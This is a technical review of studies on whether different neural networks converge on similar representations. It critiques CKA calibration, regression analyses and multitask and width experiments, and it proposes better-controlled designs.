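Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model corresponds to which layer of a vision model, so Huh and colleagues compared many pairs of layers and reported the best score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 possible pairs, while an 80-layer network and a 40-layer network have 3,200.

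The best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 144 would lie about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 3,200 about 3.6. Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, which narrows the gap but doesn't remove it. The expected maximum grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of pairs, so depth matters less than width. But deeper models also tend to be wider, which raises the chance score of each extra pair.

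### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct both problems by measuring what chance produces for the particular networks at hand. The procedure for one pair of layers has four steps:

1. Compute the score $s$ as usual.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, so that the representation of a dog in network A meets the representation of, say, a bridge in network B. Compute the score again, and repeat this several hundred times.
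3. Find the threshold $\tau$ that only 5% of the scores exceed, counting the real one among them.
4. Report $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if $s$ is below the threshold.

Shuffling destroys only the correspondence between inputs, so each network keeps its width and geometry. In the example above, shuffled scores would be close to 0.2 at width 256 and 0.8 at width 4,096. The measured 0.40 becomes $(0.40 - 0.20)/(1 - 0.20)$ and the measured 0.85 becomes $(0.85 - 0.80)/(1 - 0.80)$, both of which equal the true value of 0.25.

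When the reported score is a maximum over pairs of layers, each shuffle has to go through the same search. The researcher applies one shuffle to all layers of a network and records the highest score among the pairs. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum isn't enough, because scores computed that way still rose with depth in simulations with pure noise.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of language and vision models with 12 language models, 17 vision models and 1,024 pairs of images and captions. For each of the 204 pairs of models they computed several scores, and they correlated each score with the language model's rank in ability:

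| Score | Correlation with ability, uncalibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA, which leaves out the kernel's diagonal | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour score, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that the trend in CKA largely disappears while the trend in shared neighbours is real. The neighbour result is convincing, since calibration barely changes it. The CKA result is less clear than their summary suggests. One calibrated version still gives a correlation of 0.45, while a calibrated version of nearly the same measure gives −0.01, and two such similar measures should not differ that much. However, the 204 pairs reuse the same 12 language models, and with 12 independent observations a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. The data therefore neither establish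 a trend in CKA nor rule out a modest one.

After calibration, CKA no longer increased clearly with ability, but it still showed alignment. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbour-based similarity.

The increase in shared neighbours was strongest for the nearest ones and flattened when the researchers used 100 neighbours. A version of CKA that depends on the exact distances between close inputs showed no alignment beyond chance. So better models increasingly agree on which captions or images are close together, but apparently not on how close they are. Experiments on the causes of convergence should report both kinds of score, because a cause could affect one and not the other.

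### A possible real effect of width

Calibration removes the part of the width effect that comes from the score, but width could still change the representations themselves. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) proposes how this might happen.

In their model, every input has a few attributes from a very long list, such as "animal" or "outdoors". A network assigns a direction to each attribute and represents an input as the sum of its attributes' directions, plus noise. Different networks use different directions, but a given input has the same attributes in all of them. Two inputs that share many attributes should therefore be close in every network.

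A narrow network has to fit thousands of directions into a few hundred dimensions, so the directions overlap. Inputs with no attribute in common can then have somewhat similar representations, and which inputs do varies between networks. Randomly chosen directions overlap less in more dimensions, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.035 in 512 dimensions and 0.014 in 3,072. With less accidental overlap, wider networks would align more, which is a version of the capacity hypothesis.

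To test this, the researchers fitted sparse autoencoders to 30 representations from released models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary directions did overlap less in wider models. The models' raw vectors showed no such pattern, which counts against the simpler explanation that vectors in general are closer to perpendicular in high dimensions.

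This effect would survive shuffling, because it concerns which inputs resemble which. It is more consistent with the rise in the neighbour score than with the weak results for calibrated CKA. But the wider models in the set were also larger, and many were trained on more data, so we can't tell from this measurement whether width itself reduced the overlap.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Shuffling tests whether two networks' representations are more similar than expected by chance, but not whether training made them similar. The natural comparison for that is with the same networks before training.

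*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared trained and untrained versions of 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 800 questions from four benchmarks. Training made these models' representations less alike. Average CKA fell from 0.864 with random weights to 0.612 after training, and the neighbour score fell from 0.592 to 0.435.

The untrained score of 0.592 reflects real agreement, since unrelated representations of 800 questions would have a neighbour score of about 0.01 by chance. Shuffling would therefore not remove it. Gröger and colleagues found a calibrated CKA of zero for random networks, but their inputs were Gaussian noise. Questions in English differ in length, format and vocabulary, and a random network preserves some of these differences. Before training, attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from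 different words, probably spreads almost evenly over the text. Each question's representation would then be close to an average over its words, so questions with similar wording would be close together in every untrained network.

The 0.864 should be treated with some caution because Usama and Chang didn't calibrate their CKA values for width. They also report a CKA of exactly 0.000 at the embedding layer, the lookup table that turns pieces of words into vectors, and attribute it to the models' different vocabularies. But even unrelated vectors would score well above zero with only 800 inputs, as the noise example shows. One would expect exactly zero if the vectors didn't vary at all. Because Usama and Chang used the last position of each prompt, this would happen if every prompt ended with the same characters.

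An average over 14 trained models doesn't test the platonic hypothesis, which predicts that strong trained models are more alike than weak trained ones. That prediction could hold even if both were less alike than untrained models. Their interpretation, that convergence after training is a residue of common architecture and common data, would contradict the hypothesis, so it goes further than this average supports.

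The untrained baseline matters most for experiments on width. The kernel of a random network is a sum over randomly chosen units, and it approaches a fixed function of the inputs as the number of units grows. Two untrained networks of the same architecture therefore become more alike as they get wider. If trained networks also become more alike with width, the increase may have been there before training. An experimenter can check this with little compute by calculating the same scores at initialization.

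### Hard and easy questions

Usama and Chang also found that the models' representations were more similar on hard questions than on easy ones. They called a question hard if at most 4 of the 14 models got it right, and easy if at least 10 did. Average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 hard questions and 0.830 on the 224 easy ones. The neighbour scores were 0.645 and 0.584.

This bears on competence as a rival explanation, because if correct answers alone produced alignment, models should be most alike where they are right. Usama and Chang also split the questions for each pair of models by whether the two gave the same answer. CKA was higher where the answers differed (0.951) than where they matched (0.906).

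Most of the reported gaps match the raw scores, but one doesn't:

| Comparison | Hard | Easy | Difference | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 main models, CKA | 0.897 | 0.830 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 14 main models, neighbour score | 0.645 | 0.584 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| With models of 70 billion parameters and more, CKA | 0.901 | 0.839 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Four models without instruction tuning, CKA | 0.962 | 0.827 | 0.135 | 0.117 |

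The paper gives scores at five levels of difficulty for the four models without instruction tuning (further training on following instructions). The average scores for the two hardest and the two easiest levels differ by 0.118, in the same direction as the figure of 0.117, which may have been calculated this way.

A bigger concern is that part of the overall gap may come from different mixes of benchmarks among the hard and easy questions. The gap was 0.110 for science questions, 0.084 for questions about common misconceptions and 0.007 for common-sense completions, but it was reversed for mathematics, at −0.122. The unweighted average of the four is about 0.02, less than a third of the gap for all questions together. CKA gives great weight to large differences between inputs, and a set of questions in several formats contains differences that any network would pick up.

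Sample size is another possible problem. CKA rises as the number of inputs falls, which may help explain why the trained models scored 0.612 on all 800 questions but above 0.8 on each group of about 200. Sample size can't explain the gap between hard and easy questions, because those groups are almost the same size, but it could affect the comparison by answers, where the number of questions varied across pairs of models.

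The reversal for mathematics is the most interesting result for understanding what causes convergence. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed at it have to work alike, whereas other questions allow many. This explanation applies the contravariance principle to single questions. They came up with it after seeing the data, so it would need to be tested on other subjects with few correct methods, such as formal logic.

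Their results also depend heavily on the layer. They divided each model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict whether its answer would be correct. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. A study that reports the most similar pair of layers will therefore mostly describe the part of the network that processes the input.

### Regressions across released models

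When released models differ in many ways at once, one can try to separate the effects of those differences with a regression. Bangachev and colleagues tried this on the 435 pairs formed by 30 representations from 24 models. They predicted each pair's alignment from 15 features, which by their count encode ten properties of the models. For parameters, depth, width, training images, training text and year of release, they entered both the smaller and the larger value in the pair. The other three features recorded whether the pair compared text with text, images with images, or text with images.

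Alignment between two models increased with the size of the smaller training set and was higher when the older model was more recent. It was also higher between two text representations and lower between a text and an image representation. These patterns held across three datasets of images and captions. The researchers interpret the effect of training data as a result of noise, since the model trained on less data has a noisier representation, which limits how well the pair can match.

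The regression's figures for training data appear to use different units. DINOv2 is listed at 142 million, the number of images in its training set, and another image model at 2.2 trillion, apparently a count of image fragments. More importantly, none of the 15 features records the number of tasks, the optimizer or the strength of regularization, so the regression can't compare the three causes. The largest model in the regression has 4 billion parameters, while the researchers estimate that frontier models have over a trillion.

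Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested how closely the representations of 77 language models match people's. They asked each model 35,000 questions about 128 everyday objects, of the form "is a lion more like a banjo or a car?", and used its answers to place the objects in a 30-dimensional space. They then rotated and scaled this space to match one derived from the judgments of more than 12,000 people, and recorded how much of the human variance it explained. The best model reached 49%. Two models can each explain that much and still have little in common with each other, so the study is only indirect evidence about convergence between models.

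Taken one at a time, many properties predicted similarity to people. In a joint regression, which also allowed for differences between model families, several of them changed:

| Property | Alone | In the joint regression |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Higher similarity | Higher, the strongest predictor |
| Width of the representation | Correlation 0.54 | Higher similarity |
| Number of parameters | Correlation 0.45 | No separate contribution |
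| Number of attention heads | Correlation 0.52 | Lower similarity |
| Training on images as well as text | No effect | Lower similarity |

Studdiford and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. They also note that their set included few models trained on images, so the last row is based on little data.

Training objectives may also explain why models converge. Bangachev and colleagues cite Ciernik and colleagues (2024), *Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, for the finding that models with similar objectives align more. That paper is mainly about consistency, meaning whether two models that align on one set of images also align on another. If the strongest models of a period mostly use the same few objectives, that alone will make alignment rise with ability.

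A model's training objective can affect the score. Masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in missing parts of an image, align unusually poorly with other vision models in the comparisons by Huh and colleagues and by Bangachev and colleagues. Most of the deficit disappeared when Bangachev and colleagues compared the output of sparse autoencoders instead of the raw vectors. Masked autoencoders may therefore contain much the same information as the other models in a different geometry, as the stretched networks in the linear theory do.

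### Why the coefficients can't assign causes

The first difficulty is that the properties are correlated with each other. Among the 30 representations of Bangachev and colleagues, the logarithm of the number of parameters has a correlation of about 0.90 with the logarithm of width and about 0.85 with depth. Suppose that alignment depends only on the amount of training data, with a coefficient of 0.8, and that model size has no effect on alignment but has a correlation of 0.9 with data. Size will still have a correlation of $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ with alignment.

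An ordinary regression on both can in principle recover the true coefficients, 0 for size and 0.8 for data. But the correlation makes each estimate $1/\sqrt{1-0.9^2}$, or about 2.3, times as uncertain as it would otherwise be. Bangachev and colleagues used a ridge penalty to get stable coefficients. Ridge regression adds a cost for large squared coefficients, and it is cheaper to split an effect between two similar predictors than to give all of it to one. With standardized features and a penalty of 1, the coefficients in this example are

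$$\begin{pmatrix} 1+1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1+1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 \\ 0.80 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.23 \\ 0.30 \end{pmatrix}$$

The coefficient for size is three quarters as large as the one for data, even though size has no effect on alignment. Sampling error can't explain this, because the calculation uses the exact correlations. The coefficients are stable and may predict alignment well for similar models, but they don't measure the effect of enlarging a model while keeping its data fixed.

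The 435 pairs also provide less evidence than 435 independent data points would. Each of the 30 representations appears in 29 pairs, so one unusual model affects 29 of the data points. An analysis has to resample whole models, rather than pairs, to get accurate error bars.

Even when predictors are uncorrelated, a regression coefficient may not measure the effect of interest. Studdiford and colleagues found only low to moderate overlap among their predictors, yet the number of parameters no longer contributed once the regression included width. Widening a network is one of the main ways to enlarge it, so holding width fixed removes part of the effect of size. The coefficient for attention heads has a similar problem. In most models the heads divide the width among themselves, so adding heads at a fixed width makes each head narrower. A negative coefficient for heads is therefore compatible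 with a benefit from adding heads and width together.

A regression can adjust only for the variables it includes. Companies that train larger models also tend to filter their data more carefully and tune their optimizers better, and they rarely publish the details. If such choices raise alignment, the regression will attribute their effect to size, data or year of release. Adding more released models doesn't help, because they come from companies with the same habits.

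### Comparisons within one model

Some released models come in several versions, which differ in fewer ways than unrelated models do and so allow better comparisons. Huh and colleagues included CLIP, a vision model that learns to match images with captions, both in its original form and after further training to classify images. The original aligned more with language models than other vision models did, and the further training lowered its alignment. The network's size and architecture stayed the same, so capacity can't explain the drop, but a narrower task might. However, classification also replaced an objective that used captions, and a vision model trained on captions would be expected to resemble a language model. The drop could therefore also come from less overlap between CLIP's task and the language models' task.

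The language model OLMo is available at successive stages of training. Studdiford and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version explained 18% of the variance in human judgments before instruction tuning and 35% after training on example answers. The 13-billion-parameter version went from 30% to 39%. Within each version, size again stayed the same while the variety of tasks grew. The measurement is the weak point here because it relies on the model's answers to questions. A model that has learned to follow instructions will answer more reliably, which could raise its score even if its internal representations hadn't changed.

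The cleanest of these comparisons varies the inputs and leaves both networks unchanged. Bangachev and colleagues sorted the most common English words by frequency and measured alignment between pairs of models on successive groups of 500 words. Alignment was higher for more frequent words, and the drop in alignment for rarer words was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is a word's frequency. The error of an average depends on the number of observations in the same way. The pattern remained when they used only words that every model treats as a single unit, and when they used only nouns.

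Since each comparison is within the same pair of models, differences in size, optimizer or number of tasks can't produce this result. Frequent words also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how many different contexts they appear in, so the number of exposures may not be the only cause. But the result suggests that two networks can become more aligned on an input just because both saw it more often. An experiment that adds tasks built from the same inputs also adds exposures to those inputs, so it needs control networks that see the inputs equally often but train on fewer tasks.

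## Experiments that vary the number of tasks

Researchers who train their own networks can fix the size, architecture and optimizer and change only the tasks. Few have done this and then compared separate networks with each other. Earlier multitask experiments mostly tested whether extra tasks help a network learn, or how they change its own representation, but some used controls that the newer work lacks.

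### Early multitask experiments

Caruana, in *Multitask Learning* (1997), found that networks trained on several related tasks at once often did better on the main task. The extra tasks could have helped for reasons unrelated to the information in their labels. Their error signals could act as noise, which sometimes helps learning, or speed up learning in the first layer, or the tasks could use up spare capacity. Caruana therefore shuffled the extra labels among the training examples, which kept each task's mix of labels but removed their relation to the inputs. The benefit disappeared, so it had come from the information in the labels. Shuffled tasks still use up capacity, and Caruana dealt with that possibility separately by trying networks of many sizes.

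Caruana also ran a small test of the idea behind the multitask hypothesis. The first task had two good solutions, A and B, and the second had A and C. Networks trained on one task were equally likely to reach either of its solutions, so two networks trained on the first task would agree about half the time. Networks trained on both tasks usually reached A for both, so two of them would usually agree. Caruana then changed the first task so that training on it alone always led to B. Networks trained on both tasks still reached B for the first and usually reached C for the second, even though A would have worked for both. The counting argument predicts the first result but not the second, which shows that training can miss a solution that suits every task.

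Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, asked whether multitask training could explain representations that neuroscientists have found in the brain. They described each artificial stimulus with five hidden numbers, which a fixed network scrambled into a 500-unit input. A second network learned to answer random yes-or-no questions about the hidden numbers, with each question counting as one task. To see whether its representation had recovered the numbers, they fitted a linear readout on half of the possible stimuli and tested it on the other half. With one task, the representation collapsed onto a single dimension and the readout failed. A readout of categories exceeded 90% accuracy with eight tasks, and a readout of the numbers themselves explained over 80% of the variance with nine.

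Every network trained on 10,000 examples. This kept the inputs fixed, but the number of labels grew with the number of tasks, from 10,000 for one task to 80,000 for eight. In another version, each example had a label for only one randomly chosen task, so the number of labels stayed at 10,000. The two readouts then reached the same thresholds at 11 and 14 tasks. With 14 tasks, each task had only about 700 labels. This is good evidence that adding tasks can change a representation even when the amount of labelled data doesn't grow.

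However, Johnston and Fusi measured whether a network recovers the hidden numbers, which is different from whether two networks align. Their "grid tasks" illustrate the difference. They cut the space of stimuli into cells and assigned each cell to "yes" or "no" at random. Networks trained only on such tasks did not recover the hidden numbers, even with 15 tasks. But two of them could still align. Cutting each of the five numbers in half gives 32 cells. If each network's representation simply copied its own labels, two networks with $P$ separate grid tasks each would have an expected CKA of about

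$$\frac{P}{P+30}$$

This is a third for 15 tasks and 0.9 for about 300. With enough random tasks, all cells end up about equally far apart in both networks, so the networks would converge on a representation that does not preserve the geometry of the hidden numbers.

### Seven tasks on one map

Park compared networks that have no task in common, as a test of breadth requires. The "world" is a flat map of 5,075 real cities, each with more than 100,000 people. Each city's name is a random number, so it gives no hint of the city's location. The networks learn from rows of text such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", one character at a time, and never receive coordinates.

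| Task | Cities in each question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Two | A number |
| Triangle area | Three | A number |
| Angle | Three | Degrees |
| Compass | Two | One of eight directions |
| Perimeter | Several | A number |
| Inside | One, plus several others | Whether the first city lies within the outline of the others |
| Crossing | Four | Whether two line segments cross |

All the networks in the main comparison were six-layer transformers of width 128 with the same optimizer settings. Park trained them on single tasks, pairs of tasks and triples, using three seeds. Park represented each city by joining a network's activations at the last digit of the city's name and at the punctuation mark after it into a vector of 256 numbers.

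Networks trained on single tasks arranged the cities in very different ways. The distance task produced thread-like shapes, the angle task a two-dimensional sheet, and the compass task separate clusters. At layer 5, CKA between networks trained on different single tasks was as low as 0.48. For networks trained on two tasks, it was above 0.84 for every pair in Park's main comparison. When Park averaged only over pairs of networks with no task in common, CKA rose from one task to two and levelled off near 0.85 in layers 4 to 6. In layer 3, it continued to rise with a third task.

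Two networks that learned the same pair of tasks from different seeds had a CKA of at least 0.89. So networks with no task in common were almost as similar as networks with identical tasks, which may be why a third task added so little. Width doesn't explain the high scores, because unrelated noise with 256 numbers for each of about 4,500 cities would have a CKA of only about 0.05.

For every task except crossing, training on that task alone was enough for a linear readout to recover the cities' coordinates almost perfectly. This makes sense, because the distances from one city to many others determine its location. So the rise in CKA doesn't mean that the second task taught the networks where the cities are. The theorem of Vafidis and colleagues, in which added tasks supply missing information about the world, therefore doesn't explain the rise.

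A later version of the study, *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence* (2026), gives a better explanation. All the networks contain a linear map of the world, and multitask training amplifies it until it accounts for most of the variance. CKA gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance, so this alone can raise it. Suppose the map takes up two dimensions with variance $v$ each, and each network also has two dimensions of its own with variance 1, unrelated to anything in the other network. Then

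$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{v^2}{v^2+1}$$

CKA is 0.5 when $v=1$ and 0.85 when $v=2.4$, although the networks share the same information in both cases. Canonical correlation would not change. Park reports only CKA, so it isn't clear how much of the convergence comes from amplifying a map that was already there.

In the linear theory, task breadth makes the geometry of two networks agree only if their training shares a bias. Park's networks all used the same optimizer and weight decay, so the experiment tests the effect of breadth under a shared bias. The result could differ if each network used a different optimizer.

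### The effect of individual tasks

The crossing task complicates the comparison because networks trained on it alone never learned it. Their accuracy stayed near chance, no readout could recover the coordinates, and their CKA with other networks was close to zero. But networks did learn the crossing task when they were trained on it together with any one of the other tasks. Park suggests that the network learns a map of the cities from the other task and can then use it for the crossing task. Caruana described this mechanism in 1997 as "eavesdropping", where a feature that is hard to learn from one task may be easy to learn from another.

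Because of this failure, Park left the crossing task out of the single-task average. Including it would have exaggerated the rise by comparing networks that had learned their tasks with networks that had not. But Park's counts of 105 pairs of two-task networks and 70 pairs of three-task networks include combinations with crossing, so the averages don't cover the same tasks. Excluding crossing from every average would fix this and still leave 45 pairs of two-task networks and 10 pairs of three-task networks.

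The failed networks had the same architecture and read the same city names as the others, but their CKA was near zero. This suggests that the shared architecture and city names contribute little to the high scores elsewhere.

The distance task may matter even more, because its representations were unusually different from those of other tasks. Without the crossing task, there are 15 pairs of single tasks, five of which include distance. In the two-task networks, distance is always trained with another task, which could make its representations more like the others. Some of the rise could therefore come from distance no longer being trained alone, and an average without distance would show how much.

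Three seeds are few, but the pattern appeared in all three, and the difference between 0.48 and 0.84 is large. A more serious limitation is that there are only seven tasks, all smooth geometric questions about one small map. More seeds wouldn't show whether breadth has the same effect with other kinds of tasks. Networks that share no tasks may also have been trained on closely related ones. For example, the perimeter of a triangle is the sum of three distances.

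Park also tested whether a network trained on many tasks uses a single map. After training one network on all seven tasks, Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and taught the network about them through one or two tasks at a time. When the network learned about the new cities through the angle task, it could use them in every other task, but learning about them through the distance task helped only with distance. In the two-task runs that included distance, a readout fitted on the old cities located the new ones with errors nearly ten times as large as in the other runs. So the seven-task network had a clear map of the old cities but did not always use it when learning new ones. Two networks could therefore have a high CKA on familiar inputs and still learn about new ones in different ways.

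### Whether more data could explain the rise

Park concludes that "task diversity, not just data quantity or performance pressure" drives the alignment. The experiment doesn't establish the part about data quantity. Each task came with one million rows of its own, while every network trained on 42 million rows in total, counting repeats:

| Tasks | Different rows | Passes through the data | Training rows per task |
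|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 42 | 42 million |
| 2 | 2 million | 21 | 21 million |
| 3 | 3 million | 14 | 14 million |
| 7 | 7 million | 6 | 6 million |

A network trained on three tasks had three times as many different rows as a network trained on one, and repeated each row a third as often. Either difference might make representations more alike. For instance, many repetitions could lead each network to memorize its rows in its own way, and having more different rows makes this less likely.

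In general, the quantity of data is a serious alternative explanation for convergence. Balestriero and LeCun found that alignment between networks that learn from matched pairs follows a scaling law based on the number of training samples and the fraction of pairs that really show the same state of the world. The law predicted the alignment of 85 new runs before training as accurately as repeating each run with another seed would have. But Park kept the total number of training samples fixed, so this law would not predict a rise in alignment even if it applied to Park's networks. The remaining alternative explanation is the number of different rows.

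Two of Park's other results make that rival explanation less likely. First, single-task networks all trained on the same number of rows for the same number of repetitions, yet arranged the cities differently depending on the task, so the task affects the geometry even when the quantity of data is constant. Second, representations changed little after the first 15% of training, or about six million rows. By then, a single-task network had gone through its data six times, a two-task network three times and a three-task network twice. The later repetition therefore probably made little difference, although the number of distinct rows still could have.

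An easy test would be to train single-task networks on two or three million different rows while keeping the total at 42 million. There are enough rows for this, since 5,075 cities allow about 26 million ordered pairs for the distance task alone. If CKA between single-task networks did not change, the number of different rows would no longer be a plausible explanation. This result is more likely, given how strongly each task affected the geometry, but it is not settled.

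### Separating breadth from overlap

Park increased breadth while keeping overlap at zero. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) mainly studied overlap. Their three kinds of experiments together show how easily breadth, task overlap and shared data are confounded.

In "dataset splitting", two networks learned the same classes from training sets of equal size, and the researchers varied the fraction of examples the sets shared. CKA rose with this fraction for image classifiers and small language models, with a few exceptions among small autoencoders. Breadth and task overlap didn't change, so shared data alone can raise alignment.

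A "task" here can be a single class, such as recognizing trucks. In "task splitting", two networks each learned a fixed number of classes, and the researchers varied how many classes the networks shared. This kept breadth constant while changing overlap, but networks that shared more classes also shared more images. The similarity of their representations, measured by CKA, usually increased with overlap. On test images from the training distribution, though, it fell for two of the image datasets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

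Li and colleagues attribute this fall to a larger spread of features at high overlap, which they saw in a plot made with t-SNE, a method for drawing long vectors in two dimensions. This explanation doesn't work, because CKA ignores overall scale and the axes of a t-SNE plot don't measure spread in the original representation. The choice of test images is a more likely reason. Their plots for CIFAR-100 used images from classes that both networks had learned, so higher overlap meant more classes. If the CKA scores used the same images, the number of images would have changed too. If each network learned 50 classes and the test used 100 images from every shared class, there would be 1,000 images at 20% overlap and 4,000 at 80%. For networks with 512 units, unrelated noise would then have a CKA of 0.34 at 20% overlap and 0.11 at 80%. An experiment on overlap should therefore use the same test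 images at every level.

The third experiment removed the difference in training images. Li and colleagues created a dataset called ColorShapeDigit800K, in which every image contains a geometric shape and a digit and also has a colour label. Both networks trained on identical images, but with different labels:

| Level | First network learns | Second network learns | Classes | Attributes per network | Attributes in common |
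|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shape | Digit | 8 and 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2A | Shape and digit | Shape and colour | 80 and 80 | 2 | 1 |
| 2B | Shape and digit | Digit and colour | 80 and 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 2C | Shape and colour | Digit and colour | 80 and 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | All three | All three | 800 and 800 | 3 | 3 |

CKA increased from level to level. Shared images can't explain the increase, and accuracy can't either, because it stayed between 98.5% and 99.6%. But the last two columns of the table rise together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of breadth from that of overlap. At the top level, both networks learn the same 800-class task, and the contravariance theory of Yamins and Nayebi predicts strong alignment between solutions to one hard task. The information in the labels also grows, from about 3 bits per image for eight classes to 9.6 bits for 800.

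Some of the missing comparisons need no further training. Li and colleagues used ten seeds, so they could compare shape networks with each other, and do the same for networks trained on both shape and digit. Overlap would then be complete in every comparison, while breadth would range from one attribute to three. If two shape networks aligned as well as two 800-class networks, overlap would explain most of the result.

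The researchers also tried to rank the three manipulations by the mutual information between the level of overlap and CKA, that is, by how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They estimated it at 0.360 for dataset overlap, 0.566 for task overlap with identical images, and 0.747 when tasks and data overlapped together. They conclude that the combination has the strongest effect.

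Mutual information doesn't measure the size of an effect, though. If three equally common levels of overlap always gave CKA values of exactly 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the level would be perfectly predictable from CKA, and mutual information would reach its maximum for three levels, about 1.10 nats. If the values were instead 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 on average, with random variation of 0.3 around each, mutual information would be at most 0.26, even though the effect is 30 times as large. Also, the 0.566 comes from one image architecture on one artificial dataset, while the other two figures are averages over image classifiers, autoencoders and language models. For both reasons, the three figures can't show which kind of overlap matters most.

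Another study varied the task between groups of networks but kept it the same within each group. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, and stopped each one soon after it reached a set error. In one experiment, networks received two pulses separated by a delay and reported which was larger. One group also had to report the size of the difference. This is a relabelling design, because the inputs stayed the same.

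With the second output, the networks' dynamics became more alike across seeds. Huang and colleagues measured this by fitting each network with a linear rule that predicts its next state from its current one, then comparing the rules. They got the same result when they gave networks more copies of a task to perform in parallel, although this also adds inputs. But the similarity of the representations themselves, measured with a form of canonical correlation, did not change consistently. The researchers argue that this is unsurprising because recurrent networks compute through their dynamics. Still, it is a reason not to generalize from Park, who used a different measure, different tasks and a different kind of network.

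### Keeping the amount of data fixed

Repetition adds a third quantity to the trade-off between total data and data per task. If a network learns $N$ tasks, each with $u$ different rows, and makes $r$ passes through them, the total amount of training is

$$T = N \times u \times r$$

If $N$ doubles, at least one of the other quantities has to change:

| Kept fixed | What changes when the number of tasks doubles |
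|---|---|
| Rows per task and total training | Different rows double and each repeats half as often, as in Park's experiment |
| Different rows in total and total training | Each task has half as many rows |
| Rows per task and repetition | Total training doubles |

Each choice has a different weakness, so it makes sense to use more than one. In Park's setting, an experimenter could train networks on one, two or three tasks, with one, two or three million distinct rows in total, for nine conditions. Every network would train on 42 million rows, counting repeats. Comparing conditions with the same number of distinct rows would show the effect of adding tasks, and comparing conditions with the same number of tasks would show the effect of adding data. The networks are small by current standards, with fewer than two million parameters, so all nine conditions would take little compute.

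Relabelling the same inputs avoids most of the problem, because the inputs, how often each is repeated and the number of weight updates can all stay the same. But it still adds labels and outputs, and, as Caruana recognized, extra outputs can change training even if they carry no new information. Redundant labels, which repeat a task the network is already learning, are a fairer control for this than shuffled labels. Each network would have to memorize the shuffled labels and might do so in its own way, which could lower alignment and make the real tasks seem to increase it more than they do.

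An experiment can include redundant labels from the start. For example, every network could have sixteen yes-or-no outputs. A network with a breadth of one learns one question, repeated at all sixteen outputs. A network with a breadth of four learns four questions, each repeated at four outputs, and a network with a breadth of sixteen learns sixteen different questions. All networks train on the same images for the same number of updates, and their loss is the average over the outputs. The number of labels per image is then constant, and only the number of different questions varies.

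The two networks in each comparison should have separate sets of questions that depend on the same image features. ColorShapeDigit800K would not work well for this. If one network learns only shapes and the other only digits, each can discard the features the other uses, and adding more questions about shapes would not make their representations converge. A better dataset would vary four continuous features, such as size, brightness, and horizontal and vertical position. Each question would be whether a randomly weighted sum of all four is above average. Thirty-two such questions are enough to give each network its own sixteen.

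This design still leaves one difference, since sixteen different questions provide more information about each image than one question repeated sixteen times. A second version of the experiment can address this with partial labels, which Johnston and Fusi used. Each image has an answer to only one of the network's questions, and the loss is averaged over the labelled outputs, so the total number of answers is the same at every breadth. Each question has fewer answers as breadth grows, so a failure to converge would be hard to interpret, but a rise in alignment would be strong evidence that breadth causes convergence.

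| Comparison | What a rise in alignment would show |
|---|---|
| More different questions, none shared between the networks | Breadth matters, possibly through the extra label information |
| The same, with one answer per image | Breadth matters without extra label information |
| One question per network, with more images | The quantity of data matters |
| Fixed breadth, with more questions shared between the networks | Overlap matters |

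The experiment would need many different sets of questions as well as many seeds. At a breadth of one, alignment depends heavily on which two questions the networks get. If each network keeps only the direction its question asks about, and the four features are uncorrelated with equal variance, CKA is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. Over random questions, its mean and standard deviation are both 0.25. Averaging over ten random pairs of questions would give a standard error of about 0.08. Running ten seeds on a single pair would mostly repeat the same measurement, because the angle between the two directions would stay the same.

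## Experiments that vary width with the tasks held fixed

Testing the capacity hypothesis requires the opposite experiment, in which every network learns the same tasks from the same data and only the width changes. Researchers ran such experiments years before anyone proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, and most of the experiments found that wider networks learn more similar representations. But widening a network also changes how it trains, and the early experiments did not control for this.

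### The early width sweeps

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained groups of five image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The networks within a group differed only in their random starting weights. Each group used a different width, with every layer scaled by a factor between 0.25 and 7, so the last layer compared had between 128 and 3,584 units. They measured similarity with a form of canonical correlation that gives more weight to directions carrying more of a layer's activity. The wider networks were much more similar to one another than the narrower ones were.

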